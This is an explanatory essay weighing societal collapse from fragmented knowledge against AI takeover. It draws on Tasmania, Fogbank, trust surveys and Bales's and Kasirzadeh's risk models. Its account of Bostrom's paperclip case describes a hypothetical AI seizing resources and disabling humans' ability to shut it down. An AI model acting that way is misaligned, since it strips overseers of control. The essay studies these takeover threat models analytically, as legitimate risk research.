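# Societal collapse through fragmented knowledge or AI takeover: which catastrophe is more probable

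## The two catastrophes and what comparing them requires

Some philosophers and computer scientists fear an AI takeover, in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize control from humanity. Other writers think societies are more likely to collapse first through knowledge fragmentation, in which the knowledge a society needs still exists in parts, or once did, but people can no longer put it together, agree on it or pass it on. Which catastrophe is more probable depends partly on evidence about AI and history, and partly on how each term is defined, because a small change in definition can make either one more probable than the other.

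### Collapse, existential catastrophe and takeover

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of sociopolitical complexity, in which social ranks and specialised trades disappear, and central control and the rule of law break down. The geographer Jared Diamond also counts a drastic fall in population as collapse. *The risk of climate ruin*, which uses both definitions, notes that "rapid" is relative, since historical civilisations tended to collapse over decades.

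Researchers on climate change have since proposed definitions for the modern world. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a relatively rapid and enduring loss of capital and of the society's identity as a system. Fragmentation here means the breakup of states, not the fragmentation of knowledge. The paper treats mass death as a possible consequence of collapse rather than part of the definition. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines collapse by function, as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide such things as food, housing and security. These definitions differ in their details, but they share the idea that societal collapse is a large, fast and lasting loss of a society's population, institutions or complexity.

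An existential catastrophe is far rarer and far worse. It is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts such catastrophes by the future they lock humanity into: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form. Some collapses are therefore existential catastrophes, but most are not. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example of an existential collapse, in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

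Adam Bales's *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) describes AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. This means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot take it back. The definition is narrower than AI becoming powerful. It excludes a dictator who rules through obedient AI, since a human still holds the power. It also excludes gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power.

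Collapse through fragmented knowledge might begin in a country whose electricity grid has grown over sixty years. The engineers who knew how to restart it after a total shutdown have retired, and much of what they knew was never written down. Several contractors each understand one part of the control software. When a long heatwave brings the grid down, the contractors give conflicting diagnoses, officials and broadcasters back different ones, and the public trusts none of them. Water pumps and cold stores fail, people leave the cities, and the central government loses control of the regions. Ten years later nobody has rebuilt the grid, because no one could assemble the necessary knowledge in time, though every piece of it had existed in the country at some point.

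The standard illustration of takeover is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows step by step. Someone gives a superintelligent system the harmless-looking goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More computing power helps with that, so the system acquires more, which it uses to acquire factories and energy. Humans might switch it off before it reaches its goal, so it removes their ability to do so. Each gain makes the next one easier and outside intervention harder. This can end with humans dead or permanently without control, even if the system has no malice towards anyone.

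Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the paperclip case to distinguish two kinds of risk. Decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligence abruptly causes a large-scale event that ends humanity or brings an unrecoverable decline in its potential. Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions build up over time and wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Takeover corresponds only loosely to decisive risk, and fragmentation to accumulative risk. Both of Kasirzadeh's categories concern harm from AI that ends in unrecoverable catastrophe, but a society can lose its knowledge without any computers, and a collapse through fragmentation might last two centuries and then reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, uses the terms differently, applying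 them to failures that arise when many AI systems interact with one another and with institutions. Its small-scale example of a decisive failure is the "flash crash" of 2010, which involved no attempt to seize control. Trading algorithms reacting to each other sent share prices plunging within minutes.

### Four conditions of a fair comparison

Comparing the two probabilities requires holding both catastrophes to the same severity. If any societal collapse counts, collapse is more probable, because the Roman Empire in Europe, the Maya civilisation and the Khmer Empire have all collapsed, while no AI system has ever taken control of humanity's future. But those collapses were regional, whereas a takeover is by definition permanent and affects everyone. According to *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, a collapse must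 be both global and irreversible to be equally severe. Few imaginable collapses are both. Grey and Segerie, relying on earlier work, put the probability of a collapse from which no later civilisation ever rebuilds as extremely low. Anyone who accepts that and thinks takeover merely improbable must conclude that takeover is more probable than a collapse of equal severity. Kasirzadeh finds the historical record less reassuring because today's societies depend on each other far more than past ones did.

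The comparison also depends on how "existential" is defined. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition deeply ambiguous because it relies on a view of what humanity's long-term potential is worth. They prefer measurable thresholds, such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems like food supply. A bloodless takeover would be permanent but fall short of that threshold, so replacing a test of permanence with a count of deaths makes takeover less likely to qualify relative to collapse. Greaves argues that if what matters is the total amount of good in the future, impartially counted, even a takeover that wiped out humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Most people who worry about takeover would not be reassured by this, and defining the catastrophe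 by what humans lose avoids the problem.

Comparing the two catastrophes requires estimating both over the same time span. A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated period, which is why Kemp and colleagues include "within a given timeframe" in their definitions of risk. The choice of period can change which catastrophe is more probable, even when the underlying estimates stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that global collapse has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year, and that takeover has a 10 per cent chance in total, all of it in the next thirty years, while people are still learning to control the new systems. Over thirty years, the chance of collapse is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6 per cent, so takeover is more probable. Over a hundred years, the chance of collapse is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, while the chance of takeover is still 10 per cent, so collapse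 is more probable.

Forecasters also need a rule for dating slow catastrophes. A collapse that begins in 2090 and takes forty years falls in this century if they date it by its onset, but in the next if they date it by its completion. Permanence is even harder to establish, because no one can observe it when the catastrophe happens. Greaves points out that people living shortly after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could think it very likely to last forever, but could not know. Survivors of a collapse would likewise be unable to know whether civilization would recover. A forecast of either catastrophe by 2100 therefore always includes a forecast of what happens after 2100.

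A comparison needs the same kind of thing on both sides, but fragmentation is a cause and takeover is an outcome. Everyday talk of "risks" hides this difference. Kasirzadeh lists four meanings of the word in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. In the claim "Fragmentation is a bigger risk than takeover", the meaning can shift from cause to probability without anyone noticing. Kemp and colleagues guard against this by using "risk" for the probability of an outcome and "threat" for something that contributes to it.

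Suppose that serious knowledge fragmentation somewhere in the world this century has a probability of 80 per cent, and takeover 7 per cent (again invented figures). Fragmentation seems to win by a mile. But the outcome to set against takeover is collapse through fragmentation, and its probability is a product:

P(collapse through fragmentation) = P(fragmentation) × P(fragmentation causes a collapse, given that it occurs)

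If one case of fragmentation in twenty brings a society down, the product is 4 per cent and takeover is more probable. The second factor must be the probability that fragmentation causes the collapse. A society with fragmented knowledge may collapse because of an asteroid, and that collapse should not count in favour of the fragmentation argument. Comparing the probability of collapse from every cause, including nuclear war and climate change, with the probability of takeover alone makes the same mistake on a larger scale. One could also compare the causes themselves, for instance fragmented knowledge and the building of AI systems whose goals nobody intended. That comparison is legitimate, but it answers a different question and is little help in judging which catastrophe will happen.

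Comparing the two catastrophes requires a rule for counting futures that involve both. For example, governments that no longer share a trusted account of what AI systems are doing may fail to agree on shutting one down, which could allow a takeover. Fragmentation is then a risk factor, meaning something that makes catastrophes more probable without being one itself. In a hypothetical set of a hundred futures, six end in collapse caused by fragmentation, with AI playing no part. Four end in an AI takeover of a society whose shared knowledge was in good order, and in another five, fragmentation leads to a takeover. There are two correct ways to count these futures. Counting by final outcome gives nine takeovers and six collapses, while counting by original cause gives eleven futures ruined by fragmentation and four by AI alone.

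Statisticians call a related problem competing risks, where the first event to happen prevents or changes the others. A patient who dies of heart disease cannot later die of cancer, and an AI takeover is less likely in a world that has lost its chip factories. One can count futures by the first catastrophe to occur, by the final outcome, or by the cause without which neither catastrophe would have occurred. Which rule one chooses matters less than choosing it before the counting starts. Counting by outcome and listing mixed futures separately keeps the most information, and it lets a reader who prefers another rule redo the sum. Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to combine several causes, and if they are right, the share of mixed futures may not be small.

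### More probable, sooner, worse, or more deserving of attention

Someone who calls fragmentation "the real danger" may mean that it is more likely to end in catastrophe, that it will do so earlier, that the result would be worse, or that people should work on it more. People tend to confuse these four claims, and even a fair comparison of probabilities addresses only the first.

The more probable catastrophe is not necessarily the earlier or the worse one. In the invented example with the two time spans, collapse is more probable over a century, but takeover, if it happens at all, happens within thirty years. A person could accept both statements and still think takeover is worse, because a society can rebuild after some collapses, whereas a takeover is by definition something humans cannot recover from.

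The attention a danger deserves is the furthest removed from its probability, since it also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much anyone can do about it. Greaves notes that when the stakes are this large, even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could plausibly be worth a great deal. By that reasoning, the less probable danger may deserve more effort. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers argue for concentrating on improbable but irreversible disasters, because humanity gets no second try, and that others dispute that priority. Kasirzadeh calls for more work on slow dangers almost without ranking the probabilities. She wants research on how social harms compound to receive the same attention as research on superintelligence, but on plausibility she claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive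 one.

The best-known warnings of takeover come from philosophers, computer scientists and physicists who write about superintelligence, such as Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Warnings of collapse come more often from people who study history and whole societies. Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, covers 5,000 years of collapses in his book *Goliath's Curse*. *Societal Collapse* (Dahl, 2025) reviews the book as a serious warning about the present, but that warning is about collapse in general, not about knowledge in particular. Some writers fear the erosion of human skill and dismiss takeover outright. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, calls the paperclip story science fiction and predicts that people who leave their judgments to algorithms will slowly lose the ability to make them. Its author expected humanity to be impoverished but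 not to collapse, and based the dismissal of takeover on what AI could do that year. Many people belong to neither side. Grey and Segerie, for example, take seriously both a society that can no longer tell fact from fiction and a superintelligence that takes irreversible control, and treat them as dangers of the same technology.

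## Three ways a society's knowledge can fragment

In the example of the failed electricity grid, engineers had retired without passing on how to restart the system, and the public could not agree whom to believe about the fault. Both are forms of knowledge fragmentation, but they have different causes, and either can occur without the other. A third form is slower and has no moment of failure.

Lost know-how occurs when the only specialists with a skill die, retire or change jobs before anyone has learned it from them. Much of what disappears this way is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down. Lost agreement means that groups no longer accept the same facts, or the same ways of settling them. Knowledge collapse occurs when a society's shared stock of general knowledge shrinks because people stop adding to it. For example, a programmer who solves a problem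 with a private AI assistant, instead of asking on a public forum, leaves no answer there for the next person to find.

### Dispersed, disputed and unknown

Knowledge can be scattered without being fragmented. Nobody in a modern economy knows how to make everything it produces, and nobody needs to. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices spread knowledge scattered among many people. In his example, a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to learn what happened or where.

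Prices are worse at preserving skills. If the last person who can do a job retires when nobody wants it done, no price changes, and customers discover the loss only when they need the skill again. A healthy division of labour therefore needs more than a market. Someone must hold each piece of knowledge and have a successor, and other people must be able to find and use what that person knows.

Ordinary disagreement differs from lost agreement because the two sides still accept a common test. Two engineers who argue about whether a bridge is safe can load it and measure how far it bends. They have lost agreement only if one of them would reject the measurement whatever it showed, and no other engineer, court or instrument would satisfy them both. Most societies have lost agreement on some questions, and the problem is worse when there are more of them or when something urgent depends on them.

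Fragmentation differs from plain ignorance because a society with fragmented knowledge has, or once had, the pieces of the answer. Medieval doctors, by contrast, did not know that bacteria cause plague and could not have found out by pooling everything they knew.

### Tasmania and the arithmetic of small populations

Tasmania is the best-known and most disputed case of lost know-how. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

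The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians lost many of their skills because too few people remained to learn from one another. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old. In layers 4,000 years old the ratio was fifteen to one, and bone tools later disappeared altogether. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island about 3,800 years ago, although fish had apparently supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. Some archaeologists suspect that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that the Tasmanians never fished. Henrich replied that his argument would hold even if they were right, because the absence of many other kinds of tools would still need explaining.

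His model shows how a shrinking population could lose a skill even if everyone tries hard to learn it. There are N learners, and each of them copies the most skilled person in the group. Copying is hard, so a typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. The copies also vary, by an amount β, and now and then a learner does better than the master through luck or experiment. That learner becomes the master for the next round. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With a particular bell-like curve for the variation (a Gumbel distribution), the average skill of the group changes in each round by

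Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where z̄ is the average skill and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many attempts to choose from, and it grows with the logarithm of the population. Skill improves only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

N > e^(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A group needs about 620 learners to keep a skill with a ratio of 7 from decaying, and about 1,670 for a skill with a ratio of 8. Each further increase of 1 multiplies the required number by 2.7. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and left out children, the old, and whichever sex did not practise the craft, which gave him about 800 learners. On these figures, they would slowly lose the harder skill while improving at the easier one. This fits the finding that Tasmanian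 stone tools improved somewhat while bone tools disappeared.

Henrich also considered whether the Tasmanians had dropped tools because they did not suit the climate. He compared them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similarly cold and windy climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. The Fuegians kept nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven tools. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

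Archaeologists have disputed both the model and the history. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) notes that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, so a shortage of good teachers cannot explain why they stopped making bone points. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies seek out the best practitioner. Most seem to learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone learns only from a parent, or copies whatever is most common, larger populations do no better.

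Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and then update if they see someone doing better, a mixture Henrich's original paper had already covered. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, so skills change more slowly but the population threshold stays the same. The link with population size disappears only if p is zero. This is a good reply to the simulations of learning from parents, but it doesn't address the Tasmanian bone points, which Henrich and colleagues left to a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depended on one case.

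Comparisons across societies have not settled whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food running out. Two found the effect and six did not. Mark Collard, a co-author of that count, had earlier found the effect in 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013). Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which can be much larger if neighbouring groups mix. The objection is fair, but it also makes the theory harder to test. The results also depend on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes,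 Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a much smaller role for population when complexity was measured by how far the parts of a technique depend on one another.

So Tasmania is weak evidence that shrinking populations lose skills in general. Skills can also disappear simply because the few specialists who have them die without successors. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers gave this as one explanation for why people on some islands in Oceania had given up canoes, pottery or the bow. Specialists are few in modern societies too, but their small numbers may not reduce skill in the way Henrich's formula predicts. Vaesen and colleagues note that specialisation also gives each expert far more time to practise, which can raise skill even as the pool of learners shrinks. A better guide to the modern danger is a case in which a rich state let a team of specialists disperse and then needed them again.

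### Fogbank and the knowledge of weapons designers

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and dismantled the production plant in the 1990s, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed Fogbank again. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it, because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

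The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it still had the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of building a complex process from nothing, though the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. An article in a Los Alamos journal that year, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, suggests how both accounts could be partly true. The original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the modern process removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their instructions would not have included the need to keep it.

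It is less clear how much of the delay came from lost know-how. The GAO found that the agency had recognised the danger at the outset and planned to build the new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and disputes over safety rules. The agency also did not use the pilot plant as planned and started on the substitute too late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as blaming poor planning at least as much as the missing workforce. Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Advocates of new warheads used the episode to argue that old ones could not be maintained indefinitely. *Curating the Stockpile*, from the disarmament group Nukewatch, concluded instead that the agency only had to make restarting production a priority.

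In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already argued that such know-how could disappear on a much larger scale. They interviewed American bomb designers, who said their judgement took years to acquire, working beside experienced colleagues. Designers needed it to know when to trust computer models of an explosion, which were never complete. Countries that built the bomb after the United States had to rediscover much for themselves, even with help from spies or veterans of the first project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work for long enough, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, though a later generation could reinvent them, since it would know they were possible.

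The United States offers a partial example. It ended underground nuclear tests in 1992. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, describes how designers' training changed as the laboratories lost the experiments central to their work. He calls the most recent period "virtual". In a magazine issue on the problem, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its research centre for preserving knowledge and its new ways of teaching weapons work.

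Fogbank is good evidence both that a wealthy, well-organised institution can lose know-how within about twenty years and that it can recover it. The agency had money, a pilot plant, surviving samples and time, and the country kept functioning while the agency worked. A society that had to relearn how to run its water supply would have much less time.

### Agreement on facts

The people who remade Fogbank could test the result against its specification, and they agreed on what passing the test meant. Research on epistemic security examines what happens when a society loses that kind of agreement. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2020) call a society epistemically secure if it can reliably protect the processes by which people produce, share and judge reliable information. They worry about deliberate lies,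 but also about people's limited attention, mistakes spread by well-meaning people, and closed communities that may distrust anything from outside. Even with an effective vaccine, a government can fail to control an epidemic if much of the public rejects every source that could vouch for the vaccine.

Grey and Segerie extend this worry to AI. They describe AI-made disinformation campaigns that break up people's shared sense of reality until they can no longer decide anything together. They list this among the catastrophes that humanity could eventually recover from.

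For AI-made falsehoods to do this, they would have to reach people, change what they believe, and then destroy their willingness to accept a common test. Researchers have measured the change in belief most directly. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with new ones on the same themes by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About 24 per cent of Americans who read nothing agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read an original article and 44 per cent of those who read one by GPT-3. That is a large effect from an old model. But the researchers gave people the articles and questioned them straight afterwards. In ordinary life, most people would never see a given article and would meet others that contradicted it.

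Conversation may be more persuasive than articles. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training and prompting could make the models considerably more persuasive, but the methods that did so also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is worrying, though changing someone's opinion on a policy is a much smaller effect than making them give up on evidence.

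Two experiments on real social media feeds suggest that the effects can be modest. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of more than 23,000 American users around the 2020 election. Cutting what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months produced no measurable change in hostility to the other party, extremity of views or belief in false claims. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect among about 1,250 X users during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or less content that was hostile to the other party or to democratic norms shifted their feelings towards that party by about two points on a hundred-point scale. That shift is not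 trivial, since the intervention lasted only ten days and changed only the order of posts. Neither experiment could detect the effect of a whole society living with such feeds for twenty years, because the comparison groups lived in that society too.

Surveys of trust cover longer periods but cannot show causes. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 countries and territories, found that 40 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. That does not look like a collapse brought on by generative AI. In the United States, a 2025 Gallup poll found that only 28 per cent trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, down from around 70 per cent in the 1970s. The split between the parties matters more than the average. About half of Democrats expressed that trust, but fewer than one in ten Republicans did.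 People who all distrusted the same newspapers could still agree on some other authority, whereas two halves of a country that trust different sources have a harder time settling disagreements. Many of them presumably still accept the same weather forecasts and bank statements.

The decline in American trust began decades before language models existed, so AI cannot have started it, but the experiments make it plausible that AI could add to it. None of them measures whether people facing a shared emergency would still accept any common way of finding out what was wrong, and losing that would matter most for collapse.

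### Why the evidence does not carry over

All three kinds of fragmentation involve a failed connection between people, so storing more information may not help. Apprentices cannot learn their trade from an archive, and people who distrust a publisher are not persuaded by its reports, even correct ones. The public can also stop writing new books while a library keeps all its old ones. This similarity is not enough reason to combine the evidence from Tasmania, Fogbank and the American polls as if all three showed the same problem.

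These cases are evidence about different kinds of fragmentation. The engineers who remade Fogbank lacked know-how, and they could not have discovered the impurity by trusting one another more. Americans have lost very little technical skill by disagreeing about the news. A society could also keep its specialists and its trust in them while its public stock of knowledge shrank because people had stopped contributing to it. The remedies differ too, since keeping a small production line open preserves know-how but does not improve public trust, and a trusted broadcaster cannot replace engineers who know how to restart a power station.

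The probability of collapse must therefore be estimated separately for each kind of fragmentation, because a high figure for one cannot replace a missing figure for another. Stories such as the failed grid assume that a society loses know-how and agreement at once. That combination may well be more dangerous than either loss alone, since a society that still trusted its institutions could organise the relearning, as the United States did with Fogbank. But neither an isolated island's toolkit nor an experiment on Facebook can show how often the two losses would coincide, or how a society would cope if they did.

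## The argument that fragmentation ends in collapse

Writers who expect fragmented knowledge to bring societies down seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Their claims fit together into five premises:

1. Complex societies depend on pooling knowledge that many different people hold.
2. The pooling is getting worse.
3. A society that pools its knowledge badly also responds badly to shocks.
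4. A large enough shock will come.
5. The resulting failure would be global and lasting.

All five premises must be true for the collapse to be as severe as an AI takeover. Suppose someone is certain of the first and gives each of the others a 70 per cent chance, assuming that those before it hold. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If regional and temporary collapses also count, the last premise is not needed and the probability rises to about 34 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise seems likely.

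### Whether societies are getting worse at pooling knowledge

Few people dispute that complex societies depend on pooled knowledge, which Hayek illustrates with the example of a tin shortage. The systems that rely on this knowledge also rely on each other. Engineers restarting a power grid need telephones, for example, and the telephone network needs electricity. Kasirzadeh cites work by Buldyrev and colleagues on how a local failure can overload other parts of a network until they fail too.

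But a society needs some kinds of knowledge more than others. American life went on as usual while the weapons laboratories relearned how to make Fogbank. The premise matters mainly for a few necessities such as power, water, food and medicine. In most of these fields, many companies and countries hold much the same knowledge, so a society can usually survive the loss of one team.

The evidence that pooling is getting worse is much weaker. Trust in the news has fallen steeply in the United States, but the Reuters Institute's international survey shows no recent decline. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that propagandists can use language models to produce disinformation cheaply and tailor it to individuals. Bales also accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, though better AI could change that.

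Bales leaves out the ways AI might help, such as detecting false stories, because the aim is to map how things could go badly wrong. That is a sensible way to study a danger, but it cannot show whether the harm outweighs the help. Lost know-how is even harder to measure across a whole society. Know-how was lost in the Fogbank case, but one case cannot establish a trend.

### Why harms can add up to more than their sum

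Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the word "polycrisis" for a set of harms that make each other worse. The model consists of three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, accidents, unemployment and disinformation. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would have done separately. The total will then cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the claim about interaction is that

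damage(A and B) > damage(A) + damage(B)

The main reason to think fragmentation ends in collapse is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and the hospitals recovered. The same attack would probably have done far more harm in the worst weeks of Covid, when hospitals had little spare capacity.

Bales describes four ways AI could weaken a society like this. Unemployment and inequality may undermine the social contract, as more people compete for places in the elite and those who fail try to overthrow the elite with the support of alienated citizens. Repeated emergencies may exhaust institutions and leave the public with "disaster fatigue". Rich people may be slow to act because private hospitals and gated communities shield them from the damage. And disinformation may leave people so ignorant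 or distrustful that they cannot agree on what is wrong. An EA Forum post, *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, similarly argues that people will find it harder to cooperate if they lose faith in credible sources that several parties accept.

Of these four, only the damage done by disinformation is a form of knowledge fragmentation. Inequality, exhaustion and a complacent elite could weaken a society even if its citizens agreed on every fact. Evidence for the polycrisis model is therefore not necessarily evidence that fragmentation causes collapse.

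The effect of lost agreement also depends on the emergency. A vaccination campaign needs the consent of millions of people, but a much smaller group can restart a power grid if they have the know-how and someone with the authority to direct them. They can do this while the public argues about who caused the blackout, as long as the dispute doesn't divide them too. So the third premise is plausible for some shocks and doubtful for others.

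Harms can also feed each other in a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, the unemployed become alienated, and alienated people are more open to disinformation. Bales worries most about loops that lose strength slowly or not at all, and a little arithmetic shows why. If each turn of the loop adds a fraction r of the harm that the previous turn added, an initial harm of 1 grows to

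1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the loop doubles the initial harm. With r at 0.9, it multiplies the harm by ten, and if r reaches 1 the harm grows without limit. Small changes in how well a society corrects its mistakes can therefore make a large difference to the total harm. No one has measured r for a loop like this. Interaction can also reduce harm. In Bales's example, dramatic AI accidents encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other kinds of harm from AI.

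Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. The paper considers three main endings: a small group gains extreme power and keeps it, people hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls the result, or AI takes over, which would be easier if society were already in disarray. Plain collapse is not among them, though a footnote adds that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could therefore accept everything Bales says about how crises interact and still expect a polycrisis to end in dictatorship or takeover more often than in collapse.

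### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh traces the interaction of harms all the way to collapse. In her accumulative hypothesis, disruptions start in separate parts of the economy, politics or the armed forces, then spread to neighbouring systems and amplify one another. Each one also leaves the whole system less able to correct itself. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She calls it "perfect storm MISTER", after five groups of harm that have built up by then: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

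AI systems have made rational public debate nearly impossible by persistently targeting each person with tailored propaganda. Criminals hack household devices and use them together to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell a forged message from one sent by a friend, and neither can the authorities that used to verify documents. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people change their behaviour because someone might be watching.

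Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. American-led and Chinese-centred blocs run separate technological and financial systems and wage economic war on each other. Constant data collection has made breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling routine.

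The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose power, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people unwilling to believe official instructions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

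The MISTER scenario is an incomplete example of collapse through fragmented knowledge. Loss of agreement plays a large part in it, but people still know how to restart a power grid. The attack, the mass unemployment and the wars would do great damage even to a society that trusted its institutions. MISTER would count as collapse through fragmentation only if such a society would survive the same attack, and Kasirzadeh does not say whether it would. Her purpose is to show how different harms from AI could combine, so she does not need to separate their effects, but a comparison of fragmentation with takeover does require separating them.

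The scenario also shows why the claim that a large enough shock will come is hard to test. Big shocks are almost certain over a long enough period, but after a collapse people can call almost any shock "large enough", which makes the premise true by definition. To use the premise in a forecast, forecasters must specify in advance how severe a shock a society with a given level of trust could absorb. Kasirzadeh leaves setting these thresholds to other work.

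During the Covid pandemic, governments, food supplies and power grids kept working even in some countries where people disagreed bitterly about masks and vaccines. A society as divided as those of 2020 can therefore survive a shock of roughly that size, though perhaps not one that struck the power supply directly.

### Whether a connected world would collapse for good

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or leaving it unable to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly integrated than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly affect all the others. She too cites Covid, which began as a health crisis in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

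This is a good reason to doubt that a modern collapse would stay regional, but it is much weaker evidence that the collapse would be permanent, and the comparison with takeover depends on permanence. Covid spread quickly around the world, but most of the disruption to daily life ended within a few years, and the same connections that carried the virus also carried research data and vaccines.

Interconnection could make recovery harder in a way that Kasirzadeh does not discuss. When a past society fell, societies elsewhere often kept their farms, workshops and records, and survivors could learn from them or move there. A global collapse would leave no such societies, but only if it were almost total, with no large region keeping a working government and the skills to help the rest. Even the attack in MISTER hits grids on only three continents, so the economic crash and the wars would have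 to cause collapse on the others.

Kasirzadeh's reply therefore answers about half of the objection. She mentions a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a non-existential catastrophe. Her argument fits that reading better until historical evidence about recovery gives a reason to expect something worse.

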